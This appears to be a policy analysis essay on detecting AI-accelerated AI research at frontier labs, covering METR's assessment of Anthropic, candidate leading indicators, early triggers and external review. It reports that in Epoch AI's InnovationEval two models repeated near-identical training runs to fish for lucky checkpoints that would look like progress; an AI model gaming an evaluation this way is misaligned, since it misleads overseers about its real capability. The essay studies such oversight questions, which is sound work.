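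METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life", early hints that it soon might. AI was apparently speeding up research mainly by helping people. In February, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

The public evidence for the 80% is thin. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) emphasised that METR had cited no decisive evidence about the cause. But METR had seen more than it could publish, so its guess deserves some weight.

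### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

On 6 November Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, because METR had found a pace about twice the earlier rate and considered AI the main cause. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text.

The wide range of estimates is one reason for doubt. Another is that the policy also compares progress with the pace expected without significant help from AI. If the measured pace were exactly 2x and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2x, and 2x is only about 1.7 times that. With the same 80% share, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7x to be double what it would have been without AI.

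This calculation depends heavily on a rough guess. If AI accounts for all of the increase, a pace of 2x satisfies both comparisons. Anthropic's private estimate in August, just under 2x, also appears to compare research with and without AI, and it is higher than 1.7x. Given the public evidence, one could reasonably believe either that Anthropic had crossed the line by October or that it was somewhat below it.

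Anthropic's declaration of 10 November triggered the policy based on what the company expected from future models, so it did not have to establish whether the threshold had already been crossed.

Even with a forecast, Anthropic made its formal decision five days after outsiders estimated that progress had already been about twice as fast for a year. If Anthropic had forecast a speedup above 2x in August, it could have made the same declaration then. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details.

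### What forecasters had expected

Relying on forecasts works only if they are accurate, and several specialists had expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Redwood Research's April doubts about a fourfold labour speed-up may still have been correct at the time, since METR's October findings are weak evidence about April.

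Mowshowitz argues that those who were surprised should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace in public all along. His criticism is fair for anyone who read the September estimate of at least 1.5x and still expected 1.3x. But outsiders had good reason to discount a company's account of its own speed, especially when the company was about to sell shares. Part of METR's contribution was to say something similar without Anthropic's financial interest in the answer.

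On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on its tests of public models. The update reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How late the finding came

The length of the delay depends on the date it is measured from. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, about 13 months before METR published. But Anthropic's threshold is about acceleration due to AI, and nobody knows when AI became the main cause. By METR's account, that happened sometime between late 2025 and October 2026. The second row of the table is only an illustration, which assumes that AI became the main cause once staff had Mythos Preview.

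| Start of the clock | Until Anthropic's private estimate in mid-August | Until METR's assessment on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, when the scores began to rise faster | 10 months | 13 months |
| 24 February 2026, when staff first had Mythos Preview | Under 6 months | Over 8 months |
| 15 July 2026, the date of the models that METR thinks had plausibly crossed | 1 month | Under 4 months |

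The delay in finding that progress had sped up was therefore thirteen months. The delay in finding that AI had sped it up was probably shorter, perhaps much shorter. A doubling still hadn't been confirmed by November, if confirmation means ruling out anything slower, because the lower end of METR's interval was 1.5x and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x.

Most of the ten-month wait before August looks unavoidable. In February there were too few new models to show any change. In April the bend in the trend depended heavily on a single model, and the next model scored close to the old trend line. The worked example suggests that by late July, nine months in, a company could be confident of some acceleration but could not quite rule out 1.5x. Anthropic could have run a better survey or examined other indicators more closely, but it still had to wait for new models to get more scores.

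By mid-August, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2x, it considered a higher figure plausible, and one of its indicators implied 1.97x. It shared all this with METR but told the public "not yet". At 1.9x, the twelve weeks between the August report and METR's assessment produced about as much progress as five months had before.

In Anthropic's defence, outsiders know about the gap only because the company invited METR in and gave it the private version. METR needed most of those twelve weeks to check the evidence, so independent confirmation could hardly have come much sooner. But Anthropic could have published its estimate, and its doubts about that estimate, on the day METR started work.

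## Indicators that might move first

Anthropic's capability scores took most of a year to show that progress had sped up, because each new score required a finished model. The research behind a model happens earlier, so evidence about that research could arrive sooner. The main evidence is tests of whether AI can do research and records of how much of the research it already does.

### What a leading indicator has to do

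A leading indicator has to change its trend, or pass a level set in advance, before the pace of progress changes. Steady growth isn't enough, because almost every measure of AI has grown for years and so would have risen before any acceleration.

The lead also has to be long enough to act on. Suppose an indicator changes five months before the pace does, the company needs three months of readings to confirm the change, and its new security measures take six months to build. The measures will be ready four months after the pace changes, which is late. But a company that spends ten months using its scores to rule out a pace below 1.5x, as in the worked example, will not be ready until sixteen months after the pace changes.

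An indicator should also rarely move when no acceleration follows, which is very hard to check. Only two accelerations are well documented, one across the industry in 2024 and one at Anthropic in late 2025. An indicator with a 50% chance of moving in any given year would have a 25% chance of moving in the year before each of them by luck alone.

Finally, the indicator has to keep working as models improve. Many tests saturate just as models become good enough to matter. In its January 2026 report *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warned that an extreme acceleration might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

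### Tests of research skill

The most common tests set a fixed engineering goal and score the result automatically. RE-Bench, for example, compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning problems under time limits. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded on CORE-Bench about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. Such a test can give only one warning, because it can't measure further progress once it is saturated.

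A test with no maximum score stays useful for longer. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speedup. The results show that AI overtook people at this task within a year, but they don't measure how much this sped up research.

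Tests built on whole research projects are harder to saturate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

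On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for training time reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026), puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated near-identical training runs so that a lucky result would look like progress, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had SDPO in their training data but still failed to match it fully, so having the idea was not the only obstacle.

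Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

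The agents did all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas much like the authors', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious flaws, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it tried one of the two questions.

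Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. It could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's result in Epoch AI's test.

### Weak researchers and faster research

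In the same autumn, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause. That is hard to reconcile with these results, which suggest that AI can't do research.

The most likely answer is that AI can speed up research without doing whole projects. At Anthropic, a person can choose the question, notice a dead end and tell the agent to start again, all of which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. If engineering takes half of a researcher's time and AI cuts that time to almost nothing, the researcher can do about twice as much, even if the same AI working alone still has its papers rejected. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster AI research may not require full automation of open-ended work, or may not depend on the skills they measured.

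The speedup may also be narrower than it sounds. METR's estimate concerns what Chan and Huamani quote as "well specified tasks", which are the kind AI does best. In one Anthropic project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents then worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for roughly $18,000.

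A clear score can't be the whole explanation, though, since InnovationEval had one and the models still did poorly. The starting point may matter as much, because Epoch AI's agents had to improve on a strong method, whereas an agent can make very large gains on code or methods that nobody has tried hard to improve. The supervision result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. If most of Anthropic's progress comes from many small, measurable improvements, as the company argues, AI could speed it up a great deal without inventing anything like SDPO.

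The speedup may also be smaller than METR thinks, since its estimates went as low as 1.1x. Stronger models inside Anthropic might explain part of the difference too, but GPT-6 Astra failed to match a method it probably knew, which makes that explanation less convincing.

A test of complete, unaided research can stay near the bottom of its scale while progress doubles. Such a test would give better warning of a later change, when AI no longer needs people to choose the direction. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test, and think that recent models already do far better than models would have done a year earlier. General capability scores are no substitute for this kind of test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities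 index.

### Records of work inside the labs

If AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers, the best place to look is their daily work. This requires a list of what they do. Economists usually get such lists from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its entries are far too broad. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

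Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier lab into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems as they emerge. If parts of a task would plausibly become automated at very different times, Epoch AI splits it. It then rates each task by how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
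| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a broad request |
| 5 | Works alone, or nearly so |

Repeated ratings would show automation spreading from task to task, and AI couldn't saturate the list until it had automated nearly every task. But Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks matter most for acceleration. Future AI systems might also skip some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues. A simple count of tasks can mislead badly. If AI fully automates nine of ten tasks but the tenth takes half of everyone's time, output can at most double.

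Anthropic has a finer list, with 378 kinds of task, and uses it to track how much of its AI research is AI-led. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If every kind of task counts equally, it rose from about four kinds to about 98. Anthropic published the figures on 17 September and plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like this one from inside the company. Outside checks matter because deciding whether AI led a task or only helped with it takes judgment, and a company that faces new duties above some level has a reason to count fewer tasks as AI-led.

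Records of output need less judgment. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Merged code is easy to count, and any rise stands out after four flat years. But it can rise without much effect on research. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion saved changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The rate rose fourteenfold, but software in general plainly didn't improve fourteen times as fast. The measure may also become less useful as models improve, because people have to review the code. Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck, so extra help from AI might stop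 raising the count.

OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. How much this adds to output depends on what an agent's day of work is worth. If it is worth as much as a person's and people's own output stays the same, total output is 4.1 times what it would be without agents. If it is worth a tenth as much, total output is only 1.3 times as high. The amount of text that models generate has the same weakness. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this amount more than doubled per OpenAI researcher with GPT-5.6, but the extra text could come from more useful work or from work that makes no progress.

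A few records come closer to measuring the quality of the work. Anthropic found that Claude finished 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks without needing correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and the rate also depends on which tasks people give Claude. If they respond to a better model by giving it harder work, the rate can stay flat while AI does more and more of the research.

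Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With so few moments, the 13-point rise is only about twice its standard error if the two results are independent. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test is still worth repeating, because the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked judgment about what to try next.

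### Asking people and timing them

Staff surveys are the fastest indicator but among the least reliable. METR (2026) discounted Anthropic's February survey partly because METR's own earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Changes in the answers could still be informative if the company asked the same people the same question every month.

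Controlled trials don't rely on self-reports, but when METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial, it found the results unreliable. Some developers stayed away because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. Both choices probably removed the cases in which AI helped most. Task times were also harder to measure because a person running several agents works on several tasks at once.

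METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They all had the same task, which was to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

A company could run such a comparison within weeks of finishing a model, and a series of them would show whether each new model helps more than the last. This makes the comparison one of the more promising candidate indicators. However, the pilot covers only one task, speeding up a script, which is the kind of work AI already excels at. It also measures people's productivity, and it is uncertain how much gains in productivity speed up progress.

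### The indicators in retrospect

METR's date for the start of Anthropic's faster progress, October 2025, makes it possible to check which indicators would have given warning.

| Indicator | Readings | Timing against October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer | Flat in 2021–2024, rising in 2025, steeper in 2026 | Turned up to eight months before |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | A few per cent before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Rose at some point in between; turn undated |
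| Speeding up training code | 3x in May 2025, 52x in April 2026 | Rose at some point in between; turn undated |
| Choosing a better next step | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Rise came after |
| Success on open-ended coding tasks | About 26% in November 2025, 76% in May 2026 | Rise came after |
| Staff estimates of their own speedup | 4x in March 2026, 12x in October 2026 | Both came after; the polls differed |
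| AI-led share of research tasks | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 | Still about 1% five months after |
| Matching SDPO | 15% at best in October 2026 | Still low a year after |
| Shadow evaluations | Two rejections by August 2026 | Still failing ten months after |

Merged code is the only indicator that clearly changed first. Someone inside Anthropic could have noticed in 2025 that it was rising after four flat years. But with no earlier case to compare it with, they couldn't have known whether progress would speed up within months or engineers would simply write more code. Outsiders couldn't have used the warning, because Anthropic didn't publish the data until June 2026, eight months after the rise began.

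The more detailed evidence has the same problem. According to Brinsa, METR calculated its figure of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators from numbers in the private version of the August risk report. An indicator that moves early inside a company gives the public no warning until the company publishes it.

### Why the AI-led share was still 1%

The March 2026 reading needs explaining because Anthropic's scores had already been rising faster for five months. Either the AI-led share lags behind AI's real effect on research, or AI didn't cause the early part of the acceleration.

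The AI-led share is likely to lag because it counts only tasks that AI leads and misses the help AI gives with everything else. Suppose task ratings on a scale like Epoch AI's form a bell curve with a standard deviation of one level, and AI leads the tasks rated level 4 or above. If 1% of tasks are AI-led, the average rating is about 1.7, and if 26% are, it is about 3.4. As the average climbs from 0.7 to 1.7, which is a large change in how people work, the AI-led share rises only from 0.05% to 1%, which is barely visible on a chart.

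The August figure supports this. If the 26% share refers to working time, and AI does the tasks it leads instantly without affecting the others, researchers become 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Under Redwood Research's formula, overall progress then becomes only 1.12 times as fast. Anthropic's private estimate that month was just under 2x. If that estimate was roughly right, most of AI's effect came from tasks it didn't lead.

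Even allowing for lag, however, AI is unlikely to have caused all of the acceleration in October 2025. By the same formula, AI would have had to make researchers about 4.7 times as fast to raise the pace to 1.9x, or 3.4 times as fast under the most favourable of the published assumptions. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4x in March 2026, with a much stronger model, and the company thought that figure was somewhat too high. The models that appeared in late 2025 also came from research done months earlier, with even weaker tools. This evidence better fits METR's judgment that other factors influenced the early acceleration.

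A line with a single bend also can't show gradual change. If other causes raised the pace somewhat in October and AI added more with each new model, the best-fitting line could still have one bend, with a slope 1.9 times the old one. This account seems the most plausible. It implies that AI's contribution was modest in late 2025 and large by the summer of 2026, so the index left out much of AI's contribution in March but correctly showed no jump in October.

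That improves the index's record but doesn't make it a leading indicator. METR thinks the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold, and the AI-led share rose from 1% to 26% over the same months. So the share rose at about the same time as the acceleration it might have predicted. The index still gave the public an earlier signal, because Anthropic released it in September, seven weeks before METR published its assessment in November.

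## Setting the trigger below the threshold

A company without a reliable leading indicator can still act in time if it uses an early trigger, a rule that starts the required response before anyone has confirmed that the pace has crossed the threshold. For example, a company could start preparing for a doubled pace when it estimates that the pace has reached 1.3x, or when it can no longer rule out 2x. It will sometimes prepare too soon, but it won't spend months waiting for confirmation.

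### How large the margin has to be

After the pace changes, the company needs time to detect the change and then more time to build its safeguards. To have them ready when the pace reaches the threshold, it has to set the trigger at whatever the pace will be that many months earlier. If the pace rises steadily, the formula is:

trigger = threshold − monthly rise × (months to detect + months to prepare)

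Suppose the pace rises in a straight line from 1x to 2x over 18 months, and detection and preparation take six months each. The company needs 12 months' notice before the pace reaches 2x, so it should set the trigger at 2 − 12/18, or 1.33x, which is the pace in month 6.

| Months to detect | Months to prepare | Notice needed | Where to set the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 months | 1.78x |
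| 6 | 1 | 7 months | 1.61x |
| 6 | 6 | 12 months | 1.33x |
| 10 | 6 | 16 months | 1.11x |
| 12 | 12 | 24 months | Nowhere |

In the last row, the company would have to act six months before the pace began to rise. A trigger based on pace can't give more notice than the time the rise takes. If progress went from 1x to 2x in nine months, a company that needed 12 months' notice would be late wherever it set the trigger.

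A lower trigger is also harder to confirm. The index in the earlier worked example used to rise by 15 points a year, with a scatter of 2 points and a new model every two months. If its pace climbs to 2x over 18 months, scores are only 1.25 points above the old trend in month 6 and 5 points above it in month 12. A straight line fitted to the year's seven models shows a pace of 1.33x, which is the average over the year, although the true pace has reached 1.67x by the end of it. A year of data is then just enough to rule out an unchanged pace.

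A company that acts on that estimate has six months left to prepare. If it waits for proof that the pace is above 1.33x, it can't act until month 20, two months after the pace passes 2x. Lowering the trigger therefore achieves little unless the company also accepts weaker evidence.

Preparation takes less time when much of the work is already done. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August 2026, three weeks after concluding that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. But OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so the whole effort took about half a year. Anthropic may need longer to prepare for an AI research threshold, since Mowshowitz judged in August that it was not close to finishing the security and monitoring work that its policy plans.

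### How sure a company has to be

How much evidence to require depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let p be the probability that the pace has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A company that acts has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and one that waits has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the company should act when the probability is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability is above 10%.

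A policy could require the lower bound, the central value or the upper bound of an estimate to pass 2x. METR's estimate for Anthropic's index is 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it would meet only the upper-bound standard.

| Figure that must pass 2x | METR's value | Does the company act? | Costs that would justify this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1.5x | No | A false alarm is 39 times as costly as a miss |
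| Central estimate | 1.9x | No, narrowly | Both are equally costly |
| Upper bound | 2.8x | Yes | A miss is 39 times as costly as a false alarm |

The last column is based on reading the interval as a statement of probability. The lower bound passes 2x only when there is a 97.5% chance that the true figure is higher than 2x and a 2.5% chance that it isn't, a ratio of 39 to 1. A company that waits for conventional statistical proof is therefore acting as if an unnecessary precaution were 39 times worse than a missed acceleration, a weighting few people would defend.

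The company can act on the probability that the true ratio is above 2x instead of picking one of these three figures. If 1.9x is the midpoint, the interval implies that this probability is roughly 40%. Acting then makes sense if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The 40% estimate is rough because the interval leaves out the disagreements over method that gave METR results as low as 1.1x.

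The harm done by a false alarm also depends on the response. Keeping better logs takes little effort, so a company might start when there is a 5% chance that the pace is above 2x, while halting development is far more disruptive and might require a 50% chance. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements may be sensible, but it hasn't set any for AI research. For safeguards that take six months to build, the relevant probability is the chance that the pace will be above 2x in six months. If the pace is rising, that is higher than the chance that it is above 2x today.

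The main objection to early triggers is that false alarms make staff less willing to comply. If a company acts at a probability of 10%, about nine in ten of the alarms at that level will be false, and staff who have stopped work twice for nothing will be reluctant to stop a third time. This is a good argument against halting work on a weak signal, but it is much less persuasive against early security work, which the company will probably need later anyway.

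### Forecasts and the burden of proof

Anthropic's policy already allows an early trigger, because the company can act when it expects a doubling. In principle, a forecast can cover the whole margin between the trigger and the threshold. But the policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling has to be, and outsiders can't see when the company starts to expect one.

Suppose Anthropic's private estimate in August 2026, which Brinsa reports as just below 2x, meant a one-in-three chance that the pace was above 2x. Under the decision rule, Anthropic should have acted then if a miss was more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. It did not declare the threshold met until November. According to METR, the risk was still low in July, so the wait may have done little harm apart from the loss of preparation time.

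A stricter design treats a threshold as met unless the company can rule it out. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed deployment only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold or had the stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter protections against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. In June, OpenAI also announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

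OpenAI later did the same for cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's warning in December, about two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of tests in August left the company unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, 25 days after raising the alarm, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had therefore begun to act more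 than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for confirmation.

For AI research, this standard could have triggered a response about a year before Anthropic's declaration. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The median estimate among its heaviest users was that the model doubled their productivity. In a thread reproduced by the pseudonymous commenter wunan, the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk objected that Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out an imminent, dramatic acceleration. He also suspected that the users' estimates were inflated. METR now dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025, the month before the release.

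But an alarm of this kind might never switch off, because a company can never rule out a very recent change from its scores alone. In the worked example, a doubling that began two months ago adds only 2.5 points to the newest score, which is about as much as the noise.

OpenAI could resolve its doubts about Astra in 25 days by testing the model, but doubts about a pace can last 18 months, so a false alarm can use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. That adds up to five days' worth of the models' own use over 25 days, and more than three and a half months' worth over 18 months. A company applying this standard to a pace would need some other way to end the alarm, such as a trial showing that its researchers work only slightly faster with AI than without it.

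### Buffers and rewritten rules

A company can also set an alert level below the real threshold, on the same scale. Google DeepMind does this for machine-learning research. The forecasting firm FutureSearch said the company was still well short of its alert thresholds in October 2026, and estimated the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic later estimated, a sixfold increase takes about six months, and at twice that pace it takes three. A buffer defined by capability gives less time when progress speeds up, which is when the company most needs it, so it would be better to define the margin in months. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought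 the science of evaluations was too immature to justify a precise buffer. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how much further development would improve its models.

In a passage of its August 2026 report quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic calls the doubling threshold a "potential early warning" of something much more extreme, such as effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. How much warning it gives depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 35-fold growth a year, doubling the pace already produces about thousandfold growth, so the threshold gives no advance warning of the lower end of that range. If the baseline is ninefold, as in the current policy's illustration, thousandfold growth requires about 3.1 times the baseline pace. With the steady rise in the example above, getting from 2x to 3.1x would take about 20 months.

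Another objection is that companies can rewrite a trigger as they approach it. Keeping a trigger is easy while it is far off, but might delay a product once it is about to be met. By then the company may also have found faults in the wording, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a rewrite is meant to fix those faults or avoid the delay.

Anthropic's changelog has examples. In 2024 the company decided that reaching its original threshold for autonomous replication did not require stronger safeguards after all, and turned that threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation. The July 2026 revision raised the acceleration threshold by adding a second baseline. It took effect one week before the date of the models that METR thinks had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic had a good reason for the change, and there is no public evidence that it was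 trying to avoid a crossing. But the timing shows that the policy offers little protection against a company that raises a threshold to avoid crossing it.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on obvious dangers that their thresholds miss. He would rather they kept to their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because a commitment is worth little if the company can reconsider it under pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises on which people had based important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the day of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make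 similar ones.

One remedy would be to require public notice of, say, 12 months before any change that loosens a trigger takes effect. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, but the company can publish them on the day they take effect. A notice period would keep the company from loosening a trigger to avoid a crossing it already expected. Obvious mistakes could be corrected sooner if an outside body agreed.

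### OpenAI's two indicators

OpenAI counts self-improvement as Critical when either its leading or its lagging indicator is met. This is sensible in principle, because the company can respond to whichever is met first, but it produces more false alarms than relying on one indicator. If each indicator had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%.

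Critics object that both of OpenAI's indicators, a superhuman AI research scientist and several months at five times the 2024 pace, come too late. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 1x to 5x over a year and then stays there for six months. It passes Anthropic's 2x threshold after three months, but OpenAI's lagging indicator is not met until 15 months after that. In those 15 months, the field makes as much progress as it would in just over five years at the 2024 pace.

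The critics also consider both indicators too vague to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to identify equivalent progress in 2024, or name a test for a superhuman research scientist.

The best reply is that the High level, not the Critical level, is meant to be the early trigger, because OpenAI wants much of the preparation for Critical done at High. OpenAI's handling of Astra also suggests that it might act on a suspected crossing before the full several months have passed, although the wording doesn't require it to.

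This reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI would start preparing too late, but it doesn't bring the halt forward. Besides security controls, the framework suggests a report on safeguards against misalignment for a model at the High level in any category. A model may also reach High soon. According to FutureSearch, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern".

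OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

The concern behind this clause is valid because stopping alone may prevent only part of the harm, which reduces the benefit of acting in the decision rule. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, but stopping would prevent only a third of the harm from a miss, the company should act when the probability reaches 25% instead of 10%.

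Competition is a weaker argument against the other responses, because better security and monitoring protect a company's own models whatever its competitors do. Competition doesn't always prevent a pause either. In summer 2026, without any reported agreement from its competitors, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer.

### A two-month limit and an outside judge

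A 2026 proposal would replace OpenAI's two indicators with a single number, the 50% time horizon measured by METR. OpenAI would halt when it reached two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. An independent body would decide when a model had reached the limit. Because this is a capability threshold, nobody would need to agree on a baseline, wait for a trend or establish what caused it.

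However, METR can't yet measure horizons that long. Its estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. METR would need new tasks, and timing three people on each of 20 two-month tasks would take ten person-years. If horizons double every three and a half months, they would grow from 16 hours to 340 hours in about 15 months, so METR would have to start this work soon.

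The limit would also need a rule for handling uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was about four times the central estimate. A factor of four is two doublings, so a halt based on the upper bound of an interval that wide would come seven months before one based on the central estimate. The proposal acknowledges that two months is an arbitrary figure and treats having a concrete commitment in advance as more important than the exact figure.

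Independent judgment may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a company that judges itself has a conflict of interest. In the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AI self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. But the review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic itself decides that the model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review earlier, though Mowshowitz notes that it didn't for the August report.

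Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, but the terms varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

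A company could use an early trigger to start the outside review, inviting reviewers in when its own estimate reaches 1.3x. METR needed 11 weeks for its assessment, so if reviewers begin only after the company announces a crossing, their findings will come almost three months later. Starting early would also give the company much less reason to dispute the findings, because no expensive precautions would yet depend on them.

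## Measuring research output continuously

An early trigger saves time by letting a company act on weaker evidence. The company could also gather evidence faster by measuring its research output every month instead of waiting for finished models. In the worked example, monthly scores cut the time needed to rule out a 1.5x acceleration from ten months to seven. But frequent measurement doesn't show whether people or AI produced the results, and it removes only some of the noise.

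### Luck in research

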